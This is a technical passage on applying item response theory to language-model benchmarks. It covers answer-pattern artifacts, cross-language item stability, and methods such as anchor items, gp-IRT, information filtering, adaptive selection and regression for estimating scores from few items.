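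In one task, Web of Lies, the model must decide whether a person in a puzzle is telling the truth. BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose correct answer was "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose correct answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Their averages are 49% and 51%, but their rows are opposites, like those of A and C in the small matrix at the start. Most likely, each model gave the same answer every time, so the difference between them can be explained without logical ability.

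In a separate experiment with 18 language models and four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only whether the evaluator compared the probabilities of the option letters or of the options' full text. Scoring the letters instead of the full text increased the grouping by 0.091. Without SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, the increase was 0.063, so that model accounted for almost a third of the effect.

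### Translated items

Loadings can also change when the same questions appear in another language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 language models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 on Global MMLU, with 400 questions in each of seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

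They fitted one-ability IRT models to each language separately and compared the resulting item rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For unrelated rankings, W averages 1 divided by the number of languages. The last row of the table shows this average.

| 2PL parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU, range across six domains |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.53 | 0.42–0.64 |
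| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |
| Expected for unrelated rankings | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Item difficulty carries over moderately well from one language to another, but discrimination hardly does. On MGSM, the average rank correlation between two languages is 0.48 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. Dhar and colleagues refitted the parameters on separate halves of the panel and report strong agreement within each language, which suggests that translation is responsible for much of the change. Noise may account for some of it, because discriminations are hard to estimate from about 100 language models.

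The change also differs between items. Some MGSM items vary by only about three places in difficulty rank across languages, while others vary by more than 90 out of 250. To find the items that shifted, Dhar and colleagues put each language on the same scale as English, using the most stable quarter of the items. An item that was still much easier or harder than in English after this adjustment had changed by more than the language as a whole.

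Since loadings are discriminations, an analyst can't assume that a dimension found in English has the same loadings in Swahili. For a small language model that performs poorly in Telugu, a mathematics problem in Telugu mainly tests reading. Loadings might differ less between languages for larger language models that perform more evenly across them. The study fitted only one ability per language, so it doesn't show how many dimensions the combined data would have.

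### Checking whether a dimension is real

Analysts can check whether a dimension depends on one family of language models by dividing the panel in two, without splitting any family, and fitting each half separately. They then rotate one solution to match the other as closely as possible and compare the loadings. A dimension that depends on one family will appear in only one half.

Each half also needs enough language models. Land and Bikel repeated their search for wrong answer keys on smaller, non-overlapping panels with the same range of ability. Of the top 100 items, 98% were correct detections with all 114 language models, 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. A failure to replicate in a very small panel is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is false.

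Another check is to refit on later language models. Krakauer took the two periods with seven language models each, removed the first component from each period's scores, and compared the remaining correlations. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the first period to 0.13 in the second, so a "reasoning" dimension based on the first period would not have held in the second. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed strongly negative, at −0.74 and −0.77. Krakauer interprets stable negative correlations as trade-offs between abilities.

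Some negative correlations are inevitable, however. When five benchmarks load almost equally on the first component, removing it leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero for each language model. If the remainders have equal variance, their average correlation must be about −0.25. In the full panel of 19, the average was −0.24, so it is not evidence of a trade-off.

BenchMIRT's panel of language models ends in March 2025, so its reasoning and safety dimensions would be good candidates for checking whether dimensions also appear among newer models. A dimension that disappears may still have been real, because the newer models may all have mastered the ability and no longer differ in it.

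The remaining check is to rescore the same language models with a second judge or with option text in place of letters. A statistical correction is not an adequate substitute. Luo and colleagues added a term for each language model's tendency to do well when a particular answer is correct, which lowered the grouping of yes/no items from 0.96 to 0.37. In the four-benchmark experiment, they compared a similar correction with actual rescoring. The correction lowered the correlation between the letter-based ranking and the option-text ranking from 0.98 to 0.88, although it might have been expected to bring the two closer together.

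Language models differ on BBH in some systematic way that the form of the answer does not explain. In a panel of 100 language models, Luo and colleagues gave each one a separate effect for every combination of task and correct answer. Adding the two-dimensional map still lowered the held-out loss from 0.354 to 0.332, with an improvement in all ten splits. The remaining difference could be an ability or another, as yet unidentified, artifact.

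## Estimating a score from a few items

Running a whole benchmark can take a lot of time and money. Maia Polo and colleagues cite an estimate that testing one language model on HELM takes more than 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in API fees. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes a data-analysis agent whose developers retest it constantly on 519 questions, at about three hours a run. A fitted IRT model can shorten such tests because a few answers are enough to estimate a language model's abilities, and those abilities predict how it would do on the remaining questions.

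The simplest way to estimate a language model's benchmark score is to test it on a random sample of items. If the model would score 65% on a large benchmark, its score on 100 random items has a standard error of √(0.65 × 0.35 / 100), or 4.8 percentage points, and differs from the full-benchmark score by 3.8 points on average. Halving the error takes four times as many items. A more complex method has to reduce the error by enough to justify the extra work.

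### Anchor items

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo and colleagues choose items that can stand for many others. They adapted an earlier method that grouped questions by how confident language models were in the correct answer. Their version works as follows:

1. Fit a MIRT model to the answers of language models that have already taken the whole benchmark.
2. Represent each item by its loadings and intercept. With two abilities, this makes every item a point in three dimensions.
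3. Group the points with k-means, using as many clusters as the short test should have items. The algorithm assigns every point to the nearest cluster center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the clusters stop changing.
4. Keep the item nearest each center as the anchor item, and weight it by its cluster's share of the benchmark.

Suppose 1,000 items form clusters of 500, 300 and 200, and a new language model solves the anchors for the first and third clusters but not the anchor for the second. Its estimated score is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, or 70%. An unweighted average of the three answers would give 67%.

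The clusters depend on the units used for each ability. Doubling the scale of one ability halves all its loadings, so differences in those loadings count for less when k-means groups the items. Rotating the ability axes doesn't affect the clusters, because it leaves the distances between items unchanged.

Maia Polo and colleagues also tried clustering the items by their columns in the response matrix, without fitting an IRT model. An ideal anchor would then be an item that language models solve exactly when they solve the rest of its cluster. But with 300 language models, the algorithm has to compare 300 numbers per item, whereas the IRT version compares at most 16. Two columns may also match only because of which language models are in the panel.

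### Predicting the unseen items

The anchors' weighted average uses the IRT fit only to choose the items. The performance-IRT estimator, or p-IRT, also uses it to fill in the missing answers. It estimates the new language model's θ from the answers given, then calculates the chance of success on every remaining item:

p-IRT = (correct answers on seen items + sum of predicted probabilities on unseen items) / total number of items

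If a language model answers 100 of 1,000 items and gets 70 right, and its average predicted probability of a correct answer on the other 900 is 0.64, p-IRT estimates its score as (70 + 900 × 0.64) / 1,000 = 0.646. This is lower than 0.70 because, according to the fit, the unseen items are harder than the seen ones.

When a short test covers several benchmarks, all the answers can contribute to θ. A few arithmetic answers from one benchmark then improve the predictions for another that also requires arithmetic. However, any error in the fit carries over to p-IRT. If the formula leaves out an ability that many unseen items require, the predictions will be wrong even for a language model whose θ is estimated perfectly. p-IRT also does not use the anchors' weights.

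The generalized version, gp-IRT, therefore mixes the two estimates:

gp-IRT = λ × (weighted average of the anchors) + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

λ = B² / (v / (4n) + B²)

Here n is the number of anchors, v is the variance of a typical language model's scores across items, and B is the typical error of the fit's predictions for a whole benchmark. The formula assumes that the anchors' average is unbiased with variance V = v / (4n), and that p-IRT has no noise but is off by B. The expected squared error of the mixture is then λ²V + (1 − λ)²B², and the formula gives the λ that minimizes it.

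With v = 0.2, n = 100 and B = 0.02, V is 0.0005 and B² is 0.0004, so λ is 0.44. If the anchors' weighted average in the example is 0.68, gp-IRT gives 0.44 × 0.68 + 0.56 × 0.646, or about 0.66. λ would fall to 0.17 with 25 anchors and rise to 0.76 with 400, because there is less reason to rely on the predictions when the test is longer.

To estimate B, Maia Polo and colleagues divide the training language models into two groups and fit an IRT model to the first. They estimate the second group's abilities from half of the items, predict the average score on the other half, and measure how far off the predictions are. Half of a benchmark is usually far more than 100 items, so this procedure captures errors in the fit but very little of the error from estimating θ with a short test, which makes p-IRT look more accurate than it will be in use.

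The 4 in the formula errs in the other direction, because it is based on the optimistic assumption that anchors have half the standard deviation of a random sample. Clustering removes only the variation that comes from drawing too many easy or too many hard items. Even if all the items in a cluster have identical parameters and the language model has a 60% chance on each, its result on the anchor still depends on chance. Suppose a language model has a 90% chance on half of the items and a 40% chance on the other half, for a score of 65%. With 100 equally weighted anchors, the standard error is 4.1 points, against 4.8 for a random sample. For anchors to have half the standard error of a random sample, the language model's chances would have to be mostly near 6% or 94%. The two shortcuts partly offset each other but may not cancel, so λ is best seen as a reasonable default.

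Some benchmarks give scores between 0 and 1 instead of marking answers right or wrong. For these, the method picks a cutoff so that the share of responses above it equals the average score, and the IRT fit counts those responses as correct. If the average is 0.3, the top 30% of responses count as correct. This preserves the overall average, but not necessarily each language model's average.

### How accurate the anchors are

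For the main test, Maia Polo and colleagues collected the results of 395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used three quarters of the language models to choose anchors and fit the IRT model, and the rest to test the estimates. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, gp-IRT's estimates differed from the full score by about 2 percentage points on average. The error was below 4 points for every language model but one, which had an extremely low score. A random sample stratified by subject needed more than 400 items to be as accurate, in line with the calculation at the start of this section.

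The estimates remained accurate when the test group consisted of the newest language models. A harder test used 40 models fine-tuned for fields such as code, biology or finance. Such a model may do well on a few MMLU subjects and poorly on the rest, so its pattern of answers can differ from anything in the training data. Clustering by raw answer patterns became clearly less accurate on this group, while the IRT anchors lost only a little accuracy. One likely reason is that the raw-pattern anchors had much more unequal weights, so unusual answers to a few heavily weighted items could distort the estimate.

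The published 100-item version of MMLU comes from the run with the lowest test error among several random starts. Its error on those test models therefore slightly underestimates its error on other models, although the 2-point figure is an average over all the runs. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a language model that solves hard questions but fails easy ones, because the item response model was fitted to language models that mostly do the reverse.

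Anchors did much worse in She and Lin's experiment. Their test-takers were 574 runs of the same analytics agent over 52 days, as its developers changed its underlying models, prompts and tools. She and Lin used the earlier 287 runs to fit the IRT models and choose items, and the later 287 to test them. With 200 or more items, choosing items by k-means on the IRT parameters was less accurate than random sampling, even with gp-IRT.

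A simpler selection method did better. She and Lin fitted a Rasch model, sorted the questions by difficulty, divided the list into equal groups and took the middle question from each. With 100 questions and gp-IRT, the average error was 2.65 points, compared with 2.94 for random sampling. They suggest that successive versions of one agent produce too few distinct answer patterns to estimate several loadings per question. This is plausible, because 287 runs of one agent are an extreme case of the related language models discussed earlier. Ranking by difficulty requires only one number per question and is easier to get right. Random sampling was also harder to beat here than on MMLU, because 100 questions are a fifth of this benchmark but less than a hundredth of MMLU.

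### Keeping the most informative items

Anchors represent the benchmark's items. Another method picks the items that are most informative about ability, even if they are not typical of the benchmark, and then converts the estimated ability into a score. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) used this method to shorten six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard.

They measured an item's usefulness by its Fisher information, which for the 2PL is a²p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. The information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. An item tells an analyst most when p is 50%, because the answer is then hardest to guess in advance. The most informative item therefore depends on the ability of the test-taker:

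| Item | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 2, difficulty 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Discrimination 1, difficulty 2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The first item is ten times as informative about an average language model, but it gives almost no information about a strong one, which will nearly always solve it. A test made only of items like this could not distinguish between the best language models.

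Kipnis and colleagues avoid that with a procedure they call information filtering. For each benchmark, they drop very easy and uninformative items, then keep the best of 10,000 random 350-item subsets of the rest. They fit an IRT model with one ability to these items and divide the ability scale into bands that contain equal numbers of language models. In each band they select the most informative item not already chosen, if its information exceeds a threshold. A flexible regression then predicts the full score from the estimated ability and the number of correct answers.

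The bands matter because information can be concentrated in one part of the ability range. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, ranked 1,000 red-teaming prompts by their total information across all the training models and kept the top 51. The ranking of new language models on those prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.68 with their ranking on the full set. The correlation rose to 0.87 when they instead added prompts one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduced the remaining standard errors.

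Kipnis and colleagues modeled each benchmark with a single ability mainly because fitting several abilities reliably requires many more language models per item. More abilities would also complicate the bands. Ten bands on one ability become 100 cells with two abilities and 1,000 with three. Many of those cells would contain hardly any language models, and an analyst would have to decide which cells to select an item for.

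The final test has 858 items, less than 3% of the original 28,632. A model's answers to these items can be used to estimate its score on each of the six benchmarks with an average root mean square error of 1.24 percentage points, and its average score across the six with an error of 0.58 points. The six estimated abilities also share one common factor, whose correlation with the total score is 0.94.

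Kipnis and colleagues report that they halved the error of tinyBenchmarks. On MMLU, their mean absolute error is 0.97 points, compared with about 2. That estimate uses answers from all six of their short benchmarks, and the error rises to 1.25 points when only the 96 MMLU items are used. They also had data from more than 5,000 language models, many of them variants of one another, which is over ten times as many as Maia Polo and colleagues had for tinyBenchmarks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the selection method.

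Their own comparison with random subsets is more informative, because it uses the same language models and the same kind of regression. When each benchmark was treated separately, information filtering beat all 10,000 random subsets of equal size on five of the six benchmarks, and 98.7% of them on GSM8K. The margins over the best random subset were small, such as an error of 1.74 points against 1.91 on MMLU, so a random subset combined with a good regression is already quite accurate.

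They also replaced information filtering with clustering, which raised the error on the six-benchmark average from 0.58 to 0.78 points. Their version made 10 to 30 clusters and drew items from them in turn. The tinyBenchmarks method instead chooses the item nearest each cluster's center and weights it by the cluster's size.

A short test is easier to memorize than a long one. When Kipnis and colleagues fine-tuned three small Llama models on metabench's questions, the models' scores rose by 5.8 to 8.1 points on those questions, but by only 0.4 to 3.3 points on a second version of the test with entirely different items. A developer who tunes a model against one version can therefore use the other to check for memorization.

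### Choosing each item from the answers so far

An adaptive test concentrates on items near the language model's ability instead of covering the whole ability range. It starts with a guess at the model's ability θ, usually the average, and gives the model the item with the most Fisher information at that θ. It updates θ after the answer and repeats until it reaches a fixed number of items or a target standard error. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this method to language models during training. Halfway through a simulated training run on HellaSwag, the most informative items were those whose difficulty was close to the model's ability at that point.

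The share of correct answers on an adaptive test barely distinguishes weak language models from strong ones. Both solve about half of the items, because the test selects items that each model has about an even chance of solving. The analyst therefore has to convert θ into a score, for instance with p-IRT.

Spagliardi and colleagues compared adaptive with random item selection on six safety benchmarks, modeling each with a single ability. The table shows how closely each short test reproduced the ranking of ten held-out language models by their full scores. For every benchmark except SafetyBench, the number of items shown is the smallest they tried at which the adaptive test reached a rank correlation of 0.90.

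| Benchmark | Items available | Items used | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, adaptive selection produces a rough ranking with only six items, but its advantage over random selection nearly disappears by 38 items, when adaptive selection reaches 0.94 and random selection 0.93. On SafetyBench, random selection passed 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 after more than 3,000.

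One possible cause is the small panel. Only 29 language models had taken SafetyBench, and setting ten aside left 19 for estimating the item parameters. The earlier split-half tests showed that in a small panel, the highest discrimination estimates are often high by chance. An adaptive test tends to select the items with those estimates, whereas a random sample doesn't depend on the estimates. Panel size can't be the whole explanation, because adaptive selection worked on WMDP with an equally small panel.

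Overestimated discriminations also make an adaptive test stop too soon. In simulations by Kipnis and colleagues, the test ended when the standard error of θ fell below 0.1. On MMLU, one version typically stopped after 27 items, yet its predictions of the full score had a root mean square error of 3.3 points. With a standard normal prior, a standard error of 0.1 requires total information of 99, or 3.7 per item. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, a typical item would need a discrimination of at least 3.8, even if every question perfectly matched the language model's ability. Discriminations that high are suspect, but the standard error is calculated as if they were exact.

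### What one item reveals about several abilities

With several abilities, an item's Fisher information is a matrix:

I = a²p(1 − p)kkᵀ

In this notation, which Krumdick and colleagues use, a is a single number and k is the item's loading vector. The product kkᵀ is a square table of every loading multiplied by every other. For the calculation from the earlier example, with a = 1, k = (1.2, 0.2) and a 50% chance of success, the matrix is:

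| | Arithmetic | French |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| French | 0.06 | 0.01 |

Each diagonal entry is the item's information about one ability when the other is already known. The item's information about the direction of a unit vector u is a²p(1 − p)(k·u)², which is zero when u is perpendicular to k. For example, language models with abilities (0, 0) and (−0.2, 1.2) differ greatly in French, but k·θ is zero for both, so the calculation cannot distinguish them.

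A single item leaves some combination of abilities unmeasured, and so does any number of items that point in the same direction.

The simplest extension of the one-ability rule is to choose the item with the largest total information, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, a²p(1 − p)‖k‖². However, this sum does not depend on the direction of k. Suppose a pool contains many calculations like the one above and many French items with k = (0.2, 1.0), and the language model has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly. Each calculation has a total information of 0.37 and each French item 0.26, so the rule picks a calculation every time. The table compares ten calculations with a mix of five calculations and five French items, assuming a standard normal prior that gives each ability a variance of 1 before the test.

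| Ten items | Total information | Remaining variance, arithmetic | Remaining variance, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten calculations | 3.70 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Five calculations, five French items | 3.15 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Ten calculation items provide more total information but leave the estimate of ability in French almost as uncertain as before the test. Maximizing information also minimizes variance when there is only one ability, but when there are several, the variances depend on the inverse of the whole information matrix, and the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries predicts them poorly.

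Better rules use the inverse matrix directly. *On the Asymptotics of Item Selection in Multidimensional Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Lee and Li, 2026) describes two from experimental design. A-optimal selection picks the item that minimizes the sum of the variances. D-optimal selection picks the item that minimizes the determinant of the inverse matrix, which corresponds to the volume of the region where the true abilities probably lie. After ten calculations, both rules would choose a French item, which by the D-optimal measure is worth about three times as much as an eleventh calculation.

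An analyst who wants to measure only a language model's arithmetic may still need a rough estimate of its French, because a wrong answer to a French word problem could come from a weakness in either. Lee and Li call French a nuisance ability here. Their weighted rule minimizes the variance of the intended ability plus δ times the variance of the nuisance ability, where δ is a weight between 0 and 1. They prove that, as the test gets longer, no rule in a broad class has a lower weighted error. The proof applies to a test that may reuse types of item, and it assumes the item parameters are known. The result matters because a rule that optimizes only the choice of the next item might never cover all the directions a good estimate requires.

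### V-optimal selection

Krumdick and colleagues use V-optimal selection, which chooses questions to reduce the uncertainty in the predictions themselves. They begin with a list of target items whose parameters they know and whose answers they want to predict. Uncertainty in θ makes these predictions uncertain. If C is the current covariance matrix of the abilities, the variance of a target item's log-odds (the quantity inside the logistic function) is a²kᵀCk. At each step, they ask the question that most reduces the sum of these variances over the target items.

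To do this quickly, it first adds up a²kkᵀ over all the target items to get a matrix M. The reduction from asking a candidate item is then:

s = wa²cᵀMc / (1 + wa²kᵀc), where c = Ck and w = p(1 − p)

The numerator is large when the candidate item measures abilities that are still uncertain and that the target items depend on. The denominator accounts for a second item of the same kind adding less than the first. After each answer, a short formula updates C without inverting a matrix again.

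In the example, after ten calculations, the variance of the log-odds is 0.31 for another calculation and 0.94 for a French item, only slightly below the French item's starting value of 1.04. If the targets are one calculation and one French item, another calculation scores 0.025 as the next question and a French item scores 0.18. The rule switches to French because half of the predictions depend on French.

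If all the targets were calculations, the scores would be 0.023 and 0.002, and the test would continue with arithmetic. The test switches to French when more than about 11% of the targets are French items. V-optimal selection may therefore leave an ability unmeasured if too few target items require it, which is sensible when the goal is a score. An analyst who wants a reliable profile of every ability would do better with the A-optimal or D-optimal rule.

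Krumdick and colleagues chose items by V-optimality because it did best in preliminary trials. On the WILD dataset, 16 items chosen this way were enough to predict scores on 112 unseen tasks to within 7 points. The researchers also divide each item's selection score by the number of tokens the item is likely to use, because a test with fewer items is not always cheaper. A long table-reading problem can cost 60 times as much as a short question about world religions.

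She and Lin tested D-optimal selection on their analytics agent. The figures are average errors, in percentage points, when estimating the score on all 519 questions.

| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 |
| Fixed set, stratified by difficulty, with gp-IRT | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| Adaptive, one ability (Rasch) | 2.92 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive, several abilities (D-optimal) | 1.97 | 1.03 |

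With 100 questions, the one-ability adaptive test is hardly more accurate than a random sample, while the multidimensional test removes a third of the error. She and Lin attribute the gain to questions that cover abilities the earlier questions missed. But the one-ability test's Rasch model also gives every question the same discrimination, so some of the gain may come from dropping that restriction.

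The errors of all these methods shrink partly because the questions already asked make up a growing share of the score. Even with a useless IRT model, the errors would reach zero at 519 questions. Krumdick and colleagues avoid this by measuring errors only on questions that the test can never include.

She and Lin nevertheless put the fixed set into production. It was less accurate than the multidimensional adaptive test, but every run uses the same questions and nobody has to maintain software that picks the next one. The same set also worked for five other families of agents without recalibration.

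## What short tests show about the number of abilities

Maia Polo and colleagues used 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items to estimate full scores to within about 2 percentage points on average. A small sample can estimate an average well however many abilities the benchmark requires, so this result doesn't show that MMLU measures only one ability.

### What a random sample can do

Suppose half the items of a large benchmark test arithmetic and half test French, and the two abilities are unrelated. Three language models reach the same score in different ways:

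| Language model | Arithmetic items | French items | Score | Standard error with 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 70% | 70% | 4.6 points |
| Q | 90% | 50% | 70% | 4.6 points |
| R | 50% | 90% | 70% | 4.6 points |

If an analyst draws an item at random, Q has a 70% chance of solving it (½ × 90% + ½ × 50%), and so do P and R. For 100 such items, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, and the estimate is off by about 3.7 points on average. The calculation uses only the score and the number of items, so fifty unrelated abilities would give the same result as one. If the analyst instead draws exactly 50 items from each half, the standard error for Q and R falls slightly, to 4.1 points.

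The 2-point error on MMLU is therefore less than 2 points better than random sampling would give, and only that improvement is evidence that the items have something in common. Even the improvement doesn't show how many abilities there are, because it can come partly from two corrections that work whether language models differ in one ability or in ten. The first is to adjust for what earlier language models scored. If their scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, pulling each new estimate towards 70% by the right amount lowers the standard error from 4.6 to 3.4 points. The second is to adjust for how hard the chosen items are. If earlier language models did 3 points better on the 100 chosen items than on the whole benchmark, the analyst can subtract 3 points from a new model's result.

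A fit with several abilities can also beat random sampling. In the example, a few correct French answers would raise the predicted chance of success on all the other French items. To learn how many abilities there are, an analyst has to compare fits with different numbers of abilities, preferably on predictions that a one-ability fit would get wrong.

### Regression on a random sample

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested how much careful item selection adds. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. One benchmark, ImageNet, tests image classifiers. In each of 100 random trials, a method had every result for three quarters of the models but could use only 50 items to estimate each remaining model's score.

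One of the simplest methods was among the best. It draws items at random and predicts the full score from a weighted sum of the answers, using ridge regression to keep the weights small. The table shows average errors in percentage points. The last two columns come from a harder test, in which the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and then estimated the scores of the strongest 30%.

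| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 100 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Random sample with ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Weighted anchor items | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
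| AIPW | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

On similar models, regression reduces the error of a 50-item random sample by more than a third, and searching through 10,000 samples reduces it little further. gp-IRT, which uses the IRT fit to choose items and predict the missing answers, does slightly worse than regression with 50 items and equally well with 100 items. The regression has no ability parameters, so an accurate short test doesn't require an IRT model, let alone one with a particular number of dimensions.

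In Zhang and colleagues' averages, regression slightly outperforms random sampling with twice as many items, although they write that no method does. With 50 items, regression misses by 2.9 points, while a plain random sample of 100 misses by 3.3. With 100 items, the best regression misses by 2.0 points, compared with 2.1 for a random sample of 200. Doubling the sample is still a simple alternative that is nearly as accurate.

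### Stronger language models

The regression's error rises from 2.9 to 13.6 points on stronger models, which are usually the ones a developer most wants to test. The same failure can happen with a single ability, so it does not show that strong models have an ability that weak ones lack.

Suppose earlier language models average 50% on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a model near that average, the score on a random sample of 50 items has a standard error of about 7.1 points. The regression that best predicts these models' benchmark scores multiplies the sample score's distance from the average by 10² / (10² + 7.1²), or about two thirds. If a new language model solves 80% of the sample and 80% of the benchmark, the regression estimates its benchmark score as 50 + ⅔ × 30, or 70%. This is 10 points too low, although the same correction reduces noise in the estimates for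 ordinary models.

AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) avoids most of this problem. For each new model, it uses the sampled items to fit a predictor of the new model's answers from earlier models' results, then applies that predictor to the remaining items. It uses the predictions only to adjust the sample average. Suppose a model solves 70% of 50 sampled items from a 1,000-item benchmark, and the predictions average 72% on the sampled items and 66% on the others. The sample was evidently a little easy. Since 95% of the items are outside the sample, the estimate is 70 + 0.95 × (66 − 72), or 64.3%. If the predictions are useless, the adjustment averages roughly zero.

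AIPW beat plain random sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger, but the average gain was only 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. Like nearly all the other methods, it was less accurate for models whose patterns of right and wrong answers differed from those of earlier models.

Sam Bowyer, Acyr Locatelli and Kris Cao of Cohere later improved on the regression in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026). They use mRMR (minimum redundancy maximum relevance) to choose items whose results are strongly related to the total score but weakly related to one another. Their regression also gives weight to pairs of items, so solving both items in a pair can count for more than the sum of solving each. The table shows each method's root mean square error, in percentage points, when it learned from 30 language models and used 10% of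 the items.

| Method | Similar language models | A family left out of training | Strongest 30%, after training on the weakest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR with pairwise regression | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| gp-IRT | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| AIPW | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |

The new method is the most accurate for similar models and works well on an unfamiliar model family, but it fails on much stronger models. It chooses items of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may solve nearly all of them. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with the earlier regressions. Bowyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limit and recommend it for uses such as tracking a training run.

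Bowyer and colleagues compared gp-IRT with one, five and ten dimensions, and one dimension usually did best, though five gave better rankings with 30 language models and 15% of the items. This isn't strong evidence for a single ability, because a ten-dimensional fit had to estimate 11 parameters per item from the answers of at most 50 language models, and they didn't try two or three dimensions.

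Short tests can also use information that isn't in a response matrix. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, a 2026 paper, compares language models by embeddings of their stored responses, even when the models answered different questions. Any improvement in prediction could reflect similarities in the models' writing as well as in their abilities.

### Predicting scores on other tasks

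A test of the number of abilities should include predictions from one kind of item to another. Suppose arithmetic and French ability have a correlation of 0.9. One factor then explains 95% of the variance in the two abilities. But an analyst who knows a language model's arithmetic ability exactly, and nothing about its French, is still uncertain about its French ability by √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44 standard deviations. On French items with a discrimination of 1 that the model solves about half the time, this is an error of about 11 percentage points. More arithmetic items wouldn't reduce the error, and the analyst couldn't detect it from an arithmetic benchmark.

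Krumdick and colleagues collected the WILD dataset to test such predictions. Its 109,564 items make up 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks, including school mathematics, programming, chemistry, law and reading comprehension. The 65 language models come from 26 organizations and range from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems such as GPT-4.1. Every model answered every item with the same evaluation software. The main study left out dedicated reasoning models, but a small check of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 tasks found no significant loss of accuracy when it reasoned before answering.

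Each of 20 random splits used 55 language models to fit the IRT models and treated the other ten as new. Each new language model answered a few items from some tasks, and the fitted IRT models then predicted its scores on those tasks and on others. The other tasks were "unseen" only in the sense that the new language model had not answered their items. Their loadings and difficulties had already been estimated from the answers of the 55 earlier models.

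A factor analysis found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variance. A figure that high is plausible for task averages but unlikely for single items, because right-or-wrong answers to any two items would need a correlation of around 0.7. Parallel analysis supported up to three factors, so the main experiments used three dimensions, including the general ability.

### One task and many tasks

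The first comparison resembles earlier work on short tests. The new language model answers some items from one task, and the fit predicts its score on 128 other items from that task. Each method selected items in the best way available to it.

| Average error in points | 4 items | 16 items | 64 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample average, pulled towards earlier models' average | 14.05 | 8.52 | 5.01 | 4.11 |
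| Linear regression | 8.86 | 6.33 | 4.29 | 3.74 |
| One ability (2PL) | 7.68 | 5.39 | 3.90 | 3.41 |
| Three dimensions | 7.43 | 5.46 | 3.94 | 3.38 |

The one-ability and three-dimensional IRT fits both do much better than the sample average, especially with few items, so items within a task clearly have something in common. The two fits perform almost equally well, partly because the items of a single task tend to need the same mixture of abilities, so a second dimension adds nothing.

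The comparison at 128 items also can't show much difference, because the true score is an average over only 128 held-back items. If a language model has a 70% chance of answering each one correctly, a prediction of exactly 70% would still miss the observed score by about 3.2 points on average. Errors of 3.41 and 3.38 are already close to that limit. At 16 items both errors are well above it, so the tie there is more informative.

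When Krumdick and colleagues drew items at random, the three-dimensional fit did better than the 2PL on unseen tasks. Its lead grew as they used more tasks and more items, even though each task then supplied fewer items. One would expect this if tasks draw on different abilities, because answers from many tasks help to locate a model on several dimensions. Random drawing also makes the comparison fairer, because it selects items in the same way for both fits.

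In the adaptive tests, the three-dimensional fit used V-optimal selection and the 2PL used ordinary Fisher information, so the two differed in selection rule as well as number of dimensions. After 16 items drawn from 16 tasks, the three-dimensional fit had a much lower error on the MATH tasks, and the 2PL had a much lower error on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. After 128 items, the three-dimensional fit had a lower error on every task.

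The results for individual language models support the same conclusion. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained especially for mathematics, was the hardest model to predict, and the three-dimensional fit reduced the prediction error considerably. A single ability should describe such a specialized model poorly. However, the 2PL still predicted Microsoft's Phi-4 much better, even after 128 items.

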